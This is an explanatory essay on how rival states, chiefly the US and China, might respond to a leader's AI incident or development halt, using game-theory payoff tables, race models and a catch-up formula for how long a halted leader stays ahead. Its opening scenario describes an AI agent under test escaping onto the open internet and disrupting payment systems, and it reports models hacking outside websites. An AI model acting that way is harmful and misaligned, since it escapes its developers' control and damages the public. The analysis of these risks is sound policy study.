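# How Rival States Respond When Another Country Has an AI Incident or Halts AI Development

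## What can a state do when a rival has an AI incident or stops development?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work, and both governments regard it as a source of economic and military power. It also carries risks that cross borders, such as loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. A government that wants to slow down for safety therefore has to guess what its rival would do. Both countries gain time if the rival slows down too, but if it presses on, the cautious country may fall behind and still face the danger.

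Suppose an AI agent under test in the country with the strongest models (the leader) gets onto the open internet and knocks out payment systems in several cities. This is an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside its developers' control. Three weeks later, the leader's government orders every company on its territory to stop training stronger models. This is a halt, a stop to frontier development or to an AI service. A rival state whose models are some months behind (the follower) now has to decide what to do.

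### Four responses

A state can match a rival's halt by restraining its own AI development. It would set rules for its developers, such as a cap on the size of training runs, and stop funding new frontier projects. It might ask its companies to hold back open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It would also want talks on how each state could verify that the other keeps its commitments.

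A state can keep the same rules and budgets if its plans never depended on the leading country's. China has some reason to do this. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers and companies concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world, partly because they have less capital and less compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs). Four American companies alone plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. A state with China's priorities could keep its policy unchanged after an American halt and still catch up.

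A state exploits the halt when it speeds up its own AI development because the leader has stopped. The signs would be new state funding for data centres, lighter rules for developers, job offers to the leader's idle researchers, and a series of open-weight releases to win over foreign users. A state that controls exports of advanced chips, as the United States does, could also tighten those controls to make it harder for a halted rival to restart.

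Finally, the follower can pre-empt the leader by accelerating, securing some advantage or disabling the leader's project. It does this more from fear than greed, because it expects the leader to come back stronger and thinks its chance to act will not last. In *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch argue, for example, that if American AI fell behind China's even briefly, Xi Jinping might feel a now-or-never pressure to move against Taiwan.

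Diplomacy is the least reliable sign of which response a state has chosen, because a government can call for talks while its laboratories speed up. Budgets and rules for developers are harder to fake.

### An incident and a halt are different signals

When the leading country has an AI incident, the follower has to work out whether its own systems pose the same danger. If its engineers build models in much the same way, the incident is a warning about their own systems. If the leader's company skipped obvious precautions, officials may conclude only that the other side was careless. The facts will often support either reading, and people who want to continue development will prefer to blame carelessness. An incident can also show how capable the leader's systems are. If one of them breaks into well-defended computers, the follower may learn that it is further behind than it thought.

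If the leading state halts AI development while a rival continues, the capability gap shrinks and the rival may overtake it, whatever anyone believes about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the capability gap and the perceived cost of losing control as separate variables. If the leader halts after an accident, the rival has more reason to fear its own systems but also more to gain by building them.

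A halt is also indirect evidence of danger, because a government that gives up something valuable presumably has a reason. But the follower may suspect a motive other than danger. In September 2026, after several American technology leaders had called for slower development, Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, that Chinese experts thought both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who rejected a moratorium aimed to contain China and preserve US dominance. The experts were reacting to speeches and essays, and a real halt that idled data centres and angered investors would be harder to dismiss.

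### Who stops, and on what condition

The word "pause" covers several arrangements, and a rival has reason to treat them differently.

When one company pauses AI development, its domestic competitors can continue, so a foreign government may see little change in the balance between the two countries. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside websites. Both companies paused training, then largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute.

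A halt by one state binds every developer on its territory but none abroad. This is the kind of halt in the invented example, and the kind a rival is most tempted to exploit.

A conditional halt begins or continues only if other named parties also stop. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took this position in December 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), Amodei put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low" but thought it was worth trying. He thought it more realistic that democracies would adopt security and export measures that constrain China, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. These would be two separate slowdowns, without an agreement between the two sides.

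In a mutual halt, two or more states have stopped AI development on agreed terms. They could stop training new models but let people keep using existing ones.

### Four simple games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *A Primer on Game Theory*, a textbook supplement from W. W. Norton, defines its basic terms as students of international politics use them. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for a player, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best response to everything the other player might do. An equilibrium is an outcome in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither can do better by changing its choice alone.

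If the leader and the follower can each pause or continue, there are four possible outcomes. How the follower ranks them determines which game it is playing. The table shows the follower's payoffs, and the leader's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Game | Both pause | Follower continues alone | Follower pauses alone | Both continue | Follower's answer to a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
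| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Continue |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Pause |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Continue |
| Harmony | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Pause |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and go to prison for longer than if both had kept quiet. In the AI version, if the leader pauses, the follower continues because it gets 4 instead of 3. If the leader continues, the follower still continues because it gets 2 instead of 1. Continuing is dominant for both states, so they end with 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had paused.

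In Rousseau's stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to chase a rabbit. A follower with these preferences would rather stop together with the leader than win alone, so it stops if the leader stops and continues if the leader continues. The game therefore has two equilibria, and the obstacle to stopping together is a lack of trust. Jervis (1978) notes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that governments, unlike the hunters, cannot bind their successors. The follower thus has to believe both that the leader has stopped and that the leader's next government will not start again.

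In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. For AI, swerving means pausing development, and the collision, the worst outcome, is both states racing at once. Once the leader has paused, the follower can safely continue, and does. This is awkward for the leader, because the follower would have paused if it had been sure that the leader would not. Chicken fits AI only if the danger lies mainly in two states racing and cutting corners under pressure. If a single state's runaway system would harm everyone, continuing alone is dangerous too, and it is hard to see why the follower would prefer it to every other outcome.

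In the harmony game, pausing is best whatever the other side does. The follower thinks the danger of the next generation of models outweighs the value of any lead, so it would stop even if the leader continued. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) counts two rankings of the outcomes as harmony, and the table uses the one closest to the other games.

Once the leader has visibly stopped, the follower's choice depends only on whether it prefers stopping too or continuing alone. A purely self-interested follower will stop in the stag hunt and harmony games but continue in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. How it ranks the two outcomes in which the leader continues matters only before the halt, or if it doubts that the halt is real.

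In these games, a halt is a move, while an incident can change the payoffs. If the follower starts in a prisoner's dilemma and the incident convinces it that going on alone is too risky, its top two outcomes swap places and the game becomes a stag hunt. If it instead concludes that both states racing is the worst outcome, its bottom two swap places and the game becomes chicken. If it draws both conclusions, the game becomes harmony. If it attributes the incident to carelessness, the game stays the same.

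A state cannot tell from a rival's behaviour alone which game they are playing. A follower that pauses after the leader may be in a stag hunt, where the leader's halt persuaded it to stop, or in harmony, where it would have stopped anyway. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, warns against crediting clever diplomacy with cooperation that nobody had a reason to refuse. Oye also warns that conflict may reflect deadlock, in which at least one side prefers both continuing to both stopping. A follower with that preference rejects a mutual halt even if it trusts the leader completely.

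A game with only two choices is crude because it counts carrying on, exploiting and pre-empting all as "continue", although each would affect the state that had stopped very differently. Norton's primer itself calls such games "more like metaphors than accurate representations". They are useful mainly for showing what someone must believe to predict a particular response.

### The claim that a rival would race ahead

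The usual prediction is that a rival would exploit any halt. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Prasad and Welch argue this more fully in response to a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month pause. They compare AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, which had no finish line, so each country's position mattered at every moment. On that view even a short halt is dangerous, though they make an exception if safety concerns become overwhelming.

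An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, also argues that AI competition has no finish line, but draws the opposite lesson. It says competitors copy AI advances so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up their progress. By the same reasoning, a halt by the leader would slow its followers somewhat, because they would have less to copy.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to dispute it, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. The case for racing also depends on how badly a state would be hurt if its rival exploited it. Jervis points out that states that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their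 country was in that position, while the programme's supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly lead to catastrophe.

Most advocates of a halt reply that they want rival countries to stop too. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes the exchange in a dialogue where a supporter proposes a treaty with China and an opponent keeps answering that America must not stop alone. The blog quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which wants an international treaty that includes China, and the AI researcher David Krueger, who proposes that companies agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

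States have long tended to overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building, but never mentioned that both might refrain.

In a conditional halt, the leader stops only while the follower also stops, and resumes as soon as the follower does. The follower then cannot expect to continue alone for long, so it has to choose between both pausing and both continuing. In all four games, even the prisoner's dilemma, it prefers that both pause. The offer fails outright only in deadlock, where the follower prefers that both continue. But the leader has to be able to see whether the follower has really stopped, and a government that shuts down its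 laboratories in the days after an accident may do so before it has made any offer.

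## When does game theory predict that restraint will be matched, and when exploited?

The simple games take a state's ranking of the outcomes as given. Published models of technology races derive that ranking from quantities an analyst could try to estimate, such as the size of the leader's lead and the danger of the technology. In most of these models, a follower matches restraint once its fear of a disaster is strong enough relative to what it could gain by winning, but the models differ on how strong that fear must be.

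### Why competition erodes safety

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so being more careful slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

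If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is how much capability matters, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If every team knows every team's capability, those chances rise to 67% and 83%. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figure from 67% to 42%. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner of a large field is probably strong, and strong teams take fewer risks.

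In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. A leader that is further ahead therefore takes more care. Each month of a halt that the follower does not match shortens that lead. The model does not include a restart, but its formula implies that the leader would cut more corners after such a halt than before it.

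They also conclude that knowledge of rivals' capabilities is dangerous in itself. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this depends on how much luck affects who wins. Its model makes the top score more likely to win, rather than certain to win as in the earlier model, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the odds. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners then improves the odds more. When capabilities are revealed, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close drop their precautions to race harder. In the example the paper plots, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6, above which secrecy is safer.

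An AI incident can be a disclosure of this kind, because it shows some of what the leader's systems can do. In this model, the follower should ease off if the gap proves wide and race harder if it proves small. Emery-Xu and colleagues give Sputnik as an example of racing harder. President Eisenhower had put little emphasis on the speed of the American satellite programme until the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed how close the contest was. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

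The paper's example of racing in the dark is the intercontinental missile. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production but never backed this up, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans built missiles quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had 4. Both cases fit the model well, but they were chosen to illustrate its categories, so they are weak evidence that the model would have predicted anything.

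### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

In these two models, states choose how careful to be but cannot call off the race. *The Manhattan Trap* considers the option of calling it off when the race is for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It assumes, as advocates of racing do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower could also destroy its maker if control failed, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Winning the race might therefore be a disaster for the winner, and a state that understood this would rather have both sides refrain than race alone.

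The paper's illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states refrain, 1 each if both race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for a state that refrains alone. With these payoffs, refraining requires very little trust. If q is the probability that the rival refrains, refraining is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so refraining is better whenever q is above one in nine, or about 11%. But this threshold depends on the 10, which is an assumption. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, a state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would refrain.

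The same paper describes a state that races despite knowing the risk. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad, so it builds. The argument from trust therefore fails when a state thinks its rival is fairly likely to go ahead anyway, as most opponents of a halt believe.

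*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, reduces the disagreement to one inequality. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

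Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from ½ to 1 − x, so the gain is (½ − x)(A − B). If the gain exceeds the danger, c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and the follower exploits restraint. If the gain is less than c, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at ¼, the gain is 2, so a follower exploits restraint if it puts the danger at 1 but matches it if it puts the danger at 3.

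Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Countries then also weigh the benefits they get before it arrives. If cautious development brings greater benefits during that time, cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI looks distant and harder when it might arrive in the next round. A halt would therefore be harder to negotiate at the last moment. In another RAND model, from Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

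*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the internet forum LessWrong, expresses the same reasoning as a probability threshold. Suppose a mutual pause changes nothing and has a value of 0, while building alone carries a chance of winning and a chance of doom. A mutual pause is stable if the probability of doom is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because a state cannot lose to a rival that has really stopped.

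### Four outcomes of a pause

Roussel and colleagues bring most of these ingredients together in one model of a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and five quantities decide what happens:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in compute, research and wealth. It is 0 when the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1 and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
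- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states, whoever caused it. It can exceed 1, which means that catastrophe can be far worse than defeat. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues it could not.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how easily the weaker side could win because nobody knows quite what it takes to build superintelligence.
- The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner was racing and zero if it had paused. The 15% is a judgement based on expert surveys. In one body of data from over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10% or more.

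If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If one state races while the other pauses, the gap shifts by 0.15 in the racing state's favor, because the model counts the safety it gives up as added speed.

Each state has two thresholds for C. Above one of them, it pauses provided that its rival pauses. Above the other, it pauses even if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues find them by setting the expected payoff from pausing equal to the expected payoff from racing. Writing B for 0.15/σ, the follower matches a leader's pause if

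C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

and the leader pauses in spite of a racing follower if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

The remaining two thresholds have the same form with P and 1 − P swapped, and they do not affect the outcome for the values used here. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, as in the paper's first chart, the two conditions are C ≥ 5.18P − 1 for the follower and C ≥ 19.73(1 − P) − 1 for the leader. The table gives a worked example for each of the paper's four outcomes.

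| Outcome | Gap (Δ) | Cost (C) | Follower matches a pause if C is at least | Leader pauses despite a racing follower if C is at least | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | Both race |
| Trust | 0 | 3 | 1.6 | 8.9 | Both pause, or both race |
| Subversion | 0.2 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | Leader pauses, follower races |
| Safe Harmony | 0.2 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.4 | Both pause |

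In Preemption, the two states are evenly matched and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.50. A state that races against a paused rival wins 82% of the time. After allowing for the risk of catastrophe, that win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 1 = 0.70, so racing has an expected payoff of 0.57, more than the 0.50 from pausing. Both states have this incentive, so both race and end up with about 0.28 each.

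If C rises to 3, a reckless win is worth only 0.40. Racing against a paused rival then yields 0.33, less than the 0.50 from pausing, so each state will match the other's pause. If the rival races, however, racing is better than pausing (−0.03 versus −0.19). This game is called Trust, and in it each side does what it expects the other to do.

In Subversion, a catastrophe is just as bad, but the leader is ahead and would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If the follower matched the leader's pause, it would have a 12% chance of a safe win, worth 0.12. Racing raises its chance of winning to 38% and its expected payoff to 0.15, so it exploits the pause. The leader can anticipate this but pauses anyway, because it still wins 62% of the time and expects a payoff of 0.45, compared with 0.30 if it raced too.

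When the cost C is 5, racing gives the follower a payoff of only 0.04, so it matches the leader's pause. The paper calls this Safe Harmony, but it is weaker than the harmony game because the follower pauses only in response to the leader's pause. If the leader raced, the follower would race too unless C were above about 16.

Trust and Subversion differ in the table only in the size of the gap. A longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower more willing to exploit the pause. A follower that is far behind has almost no chance of winning safely, so it loses very little by taking risks. Its threshold levels off at about 4.2, and above that cost it would match a pause however far behind it was. The followers most inclined to exploit a pause are also those whose racing has the least effect on who wins. At a gap of 0.5, racing against a paused leader raises the follower's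 chance of winning from just under 1% to 3%.

The models disagree about how careful a lagging follower will be, and hostility probably explains much of the difference. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, when the stronger side is certain to win, the follower's safety level is the leader's multiplied by one minus enmity. At full enmity, the follower takes no precautions, however large the gap between them. At lower enmity, it becomes more careful as the gap widens.

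The table above assumes the greatest possible winner's advantage, W = 1. If W falls to 0.7, the follower's threshold at a gap of 0.2 drops from 3.6 to 2.2, and the outcome at a cost of 3 changes from Subversion to Safe Harmony. Doubling σ to 0.2 has a larger effect, lowering the threshold to 1.6, because a state that doubts whether superintelligence is within reach has less reason to gamble on a sprint. The atomic bomb offers a rough parallel. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. Once the estimates became more certain, the American government spent heavily to speed up the work.

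### What an incident does to the payoffs

In the earlier example of the state with the longer lead, Δ is 0.2, both governments put C at 1, and both are racing. Then an AI agent in the leader's country causes serious damage, and the leader's government stops development.

If the incident raises both governments' estimates of the harm they would suffer from losing control to 5, the follower matches the leader's pause and neither has a reason to restart alone. If their estimates rise only to 3, the leader still pauses, but the follower exploits the pause by continuing to race. Shared alarm therefore doesn't guarantee matched restraint, and moderate alarm leaves the leader worse placed in the race than no alarm. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 15% when both race to about 6% when only the follower does, because the follower usually loses and the leader's safe win carries no risk.

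If the follower instead attributes the incident to carelessness, its C stays at 1 while the leader's rises to 5. The follower would get 0.12 from matching and 0.26 from racing, so it races, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%. Roussel and colleagues leave states with different beliefs to future work, but each state's thresholds include its own C and not the other state's, so the calculation still applies.

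Between equals, an incident that alarms only one state won't change that state's policy unless the alarm is extreme. A state that put C at 5 and faced a rival certain to race would race too, because pausing would make sense only if it put C at 8.9 or higher.

An incident can also change what states believe about the other quantities, sometimes in ways that discourage restraint. Suppose both states start with σ at 0.2 and C at 2. The follower's threshold is 1.6, below C, so it would match a pause. Then an AI system does something harmful and surprisingly clever. Both governments become more afraid, which raises C to 3. They also conclude that superintelligence is closer and the path to it clearer than they had thought, which lowers σ to 0.1. The follower's threshold rises to 3.6, now above C, so despite its greater fear the follower would exploit a pause that it would have matched before the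 incident. The incident might also show that the leader is further ahead than the follower believed, which would raise the threshold further.

Other lessons have the opposite effect. If the follower decides that racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe rather than 15%, its threshold in the original example falls from 3.6 to 1.8. This is a reason to look at how likely officials say a repeat is, as well as how bad they think it would be. Abraham and colleagues note that accelerated development might also cause minor accidents in the exploiting state, and that public backlash could then stall its progress.

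### Do states behave like this?

A government is made up of many people with different interests, but the models represent it as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American administration is also playing a game against the opposition party, with a presidential election every four years. It may therefore give short-term gains more weight than the national interest would justify. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live for a very long time instead of dying of old age, which makes the prize look much bigger. The post's author replied that most government decision-makers do not take life extension into account. The mathematics still holds if W and C are read as the values held by whoever makes the decision, but an election or a change of leader could then abruptly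 alter a country's response.

Limiting the model to two players is easier to defend while so much of the world's compute and talent is in the United States and China, but a third player still matters. In the no-information version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with μ and e at 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. If another state could take the lead, the follower would gain less safety by matching the leader's restraint and would have one more rival to worry about.

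Roussel and colleagues' model allows states only to pause or race. States could also carry on while spending more on safety, roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they restarted training behind stronger safeguards in July 2026. Roussel and colleagues defend the yes-or-no choice on the ground that governments make policy in coarse steps. They expect the middle course to be rational only in a narrow "Goldilocks-zone", though they have not calculated how narrow. The omission is unfortunate because a middle course would probably be the easiest one for a nervous government to justify at home.

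The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If a loser's AI could cause one too, states choosing how careful to be while racing, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, would take fewer precautions, because their own care would no longer guarantee their safety. But if states are choosing whether to build AI at all, pausing would probably become the best choice over a wider range of risks, according to the LessWrong post, because building a second system adds a second danger.

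All the thresholds depend on what officials believe about C, whatever the real danger is. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. Most of this evidence concerns Western experts and the American public, so it bears on whether an American government might stop. Whether China would also stop depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and the paper offers very little evidence about that. The LessWrong post mentions that Xi Jinping referred to loss-of-control risks in a recent speech, though its author is unsure what to make of this. A trailing country also has a motive to profess alarm if that would encourage the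 leading country to stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning an AI race would be decisive. The case for racing assumes that at some level of capability AI gives its owner control over everyone with weaker AI. They suggest that the advantage may come only from a very long lead, say level 30 against level 15, and that rivals can prevent such a lead by stealing or distilling models, or by sabotage. Drones and other weapons also take time to build, even with advanced software. The standard reply is that AI may soon improve itself so fast that a short lead becomes a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that people are also most likely to lose control of AI during such rapid self-improvement, and a state that loses control would not gain the advantage it raced for.

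They use these doubts to revise the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and refraining alone 0 at the start. The dangers of a race then lower mutual racing to 1, and the doubts about a decisive advantage lower racing alone to 3. If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 whether or not it races. But if its rival races, it still does better by racing, 1 to 0, so a state that was unsure of its rival would still race. Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claims that a state which refrains makes its rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

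If they are right that winning is not decisive, W is lower and a follower should match restraint more readily in the model of Roussel and colleagues. The same assumption also weakens the argument for restraint in *The Manhattan Trap*, which rests on the dangers of a weapon that could defeat a superpower. Without such a weapon, much of the reason to stop would disappear along with the reason to race.

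The assumption that matters most for a halt in the model of Roussel and colleagues is that a state that "pauses" stays in the race. It develops more slowly and with perfect safety, and it can still be the first to build superintelligence, which is why a leader facing a racing follower keeps a 62% chance of winning. That describes a strict safety regime better than a halt. A country that stopped training stronger models would make no progress, and its chance of winning would shrink for as long as its rival kept working. The race in the model also takes place in a single step, which leaves no time for a follower to catch up. A leader might lose little by stopping for a while if its lead were long enough, but with a short lead it might be overtaken before it had finished investigating the incident.

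## How long would a country that stopped stay ahead?

A country whose AI is six months ahead could stay ahead for more than six months after stopping. Six months is its raw lead, meaning how long ago it had the capability that the follower has now. After a halt, the lead lasts for the catch-up time, the number of months the follower would need to reach the stopped leader. This can be longer than the raw lead because the follower made some of its earlier progress by learning from the leader, and a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to learn from. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out how much longer.

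### The catch-up formula

In Gan's model, the follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, a. Diffusion is the progress that comes from the leader's work, through publications, released models, copying, theft or hiring, and it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, δ. If the gap is G, the follower moves at a speed of a + δG. Once the leader halts, each month's progress narrows the gap and leaves less to copy, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. The gap reaches zero after

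T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u), where u = δG/a.

T* is the catch-up time, and u is the follower's gain from diffusion divided by its gain from its own research, both measured on the day of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader until then, the raw lead is G/(a + δG) months, and the catch-up time is the raw lead multiplied by (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u. Without diffusion, the catch-up time equals the raw lead, so a six-month lead lasts six months.

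Gan's main case has a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, so the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2. That requires u to be about 3.9, which means diffusion supplies about 80% (3.9/4.9) of the follower's progress at the halt. Diffusion closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. If one unit of capability is a month of progress at the old pace, the gap is 6 at the halt, 3.5 after three months, 1.9 after six, 0.7 after nine and zero after twelve. The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months. By the end it is moving at a fifth of its original speed, because only its own research is left.

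In the full version of the model, research also speeds up over time, because compute doubles every six months and better AI makes AI research faster. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms top human scientists in every field. With these additions, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

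### The 12 months are an assumption

Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group put the American raw lead at about four to eight months and estimated that China would take "approximately a year to catch up" if the United States halted. It expected catching up to take longer than the raw lead because Chinese companies use American algorithms and practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The one-year estimate was a judgment, and the group gave no calculation for it.

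Gan then chose values of a and δ that reproduce the six-month raw lead and the 12-month catch-up time. Gan says the resulting high diffusion share is not a measurement. It follows from those two inputs, so it is not evidence that China would need a year. The share is also sensitive to the raw lead. With a 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

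### Slowing down instead of stopping

Suppose the leader slows to a steady speed, v. If v is at least as high as a, the follower never overtakes the leader, because diffusion falls to zero as the gap closes and the follower's own research is no faster than the leader's. If v is lower than a, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first. In the six-month example, a is a fifth of the leader's old speed, so the leader could slow down by almost 80% and still stay ahead.

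A leader that slowed down would have a smaller lead, though. The gap settles at (v − a)/δ, so a leader moving at half its old speed would end up ahead by about 2.2 months of progress at its old pace. If an incident then forced it to stop completely, it would stay ahead for 6.8 months instead of 12.

In the full model, the leader normally uses 50% of its compute for research into stronger models, but it can keep its lead indefinitely with only 0.86%. The threshold is this low because Gan assumes that the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date, and that doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute. If the leader uses 0.5% for research and 25% for safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

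In this model, a country that loses the lead can regain it. In one simulation the leader stops for 36 months and the follower passes it. The follower then has nobody to copy, and the leader restarts with three years of additional chips and finishes first, in month 39.6. This result assumes that the halted country keeps building data centres at the usual rate. Investors might refuse to pay for them while companies cannot train new models, a possibility that Gan acknowledges but leaves out of the model.

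### What a 12-month pause does to the risk

Gan also simulates the risk of a catastrophe, again starting from an AI Futures Project judgment, in this case that full-speed development carries a 75% risk for the leader alone. The simulated risk is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months and then resumes at full speed, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. Gan presents these figures as results of an illustrative scenario, so the differences between policies deserve more attention than the percentages themselves.

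Most of the benefit depends on how the leader uses the year. The risk is 29% if the leader moves its research compute into safety work and what it learns makes every later model less dangerous. If it instead uses all its compute to serve customers, the risk is 71% and it also loses its lead.

| Leader's policy while the follower races | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Part of that risk from the follower | Risk if both countries run to completion |
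|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, compute moved to safety | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute for customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87% | 36% | 97% |

A unilateral pause looks almost as good as a mutual one here, but it uses up the entire lead, while a mutual pause can continue past the twelfth month. The 29% figure also rests on the strong assumption that the first country whose AI reaches the top of the scale can then make the other country's AI safe too, perhaps through some defensive intervention, so the simulation ends at that point. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own development, a unilateral pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

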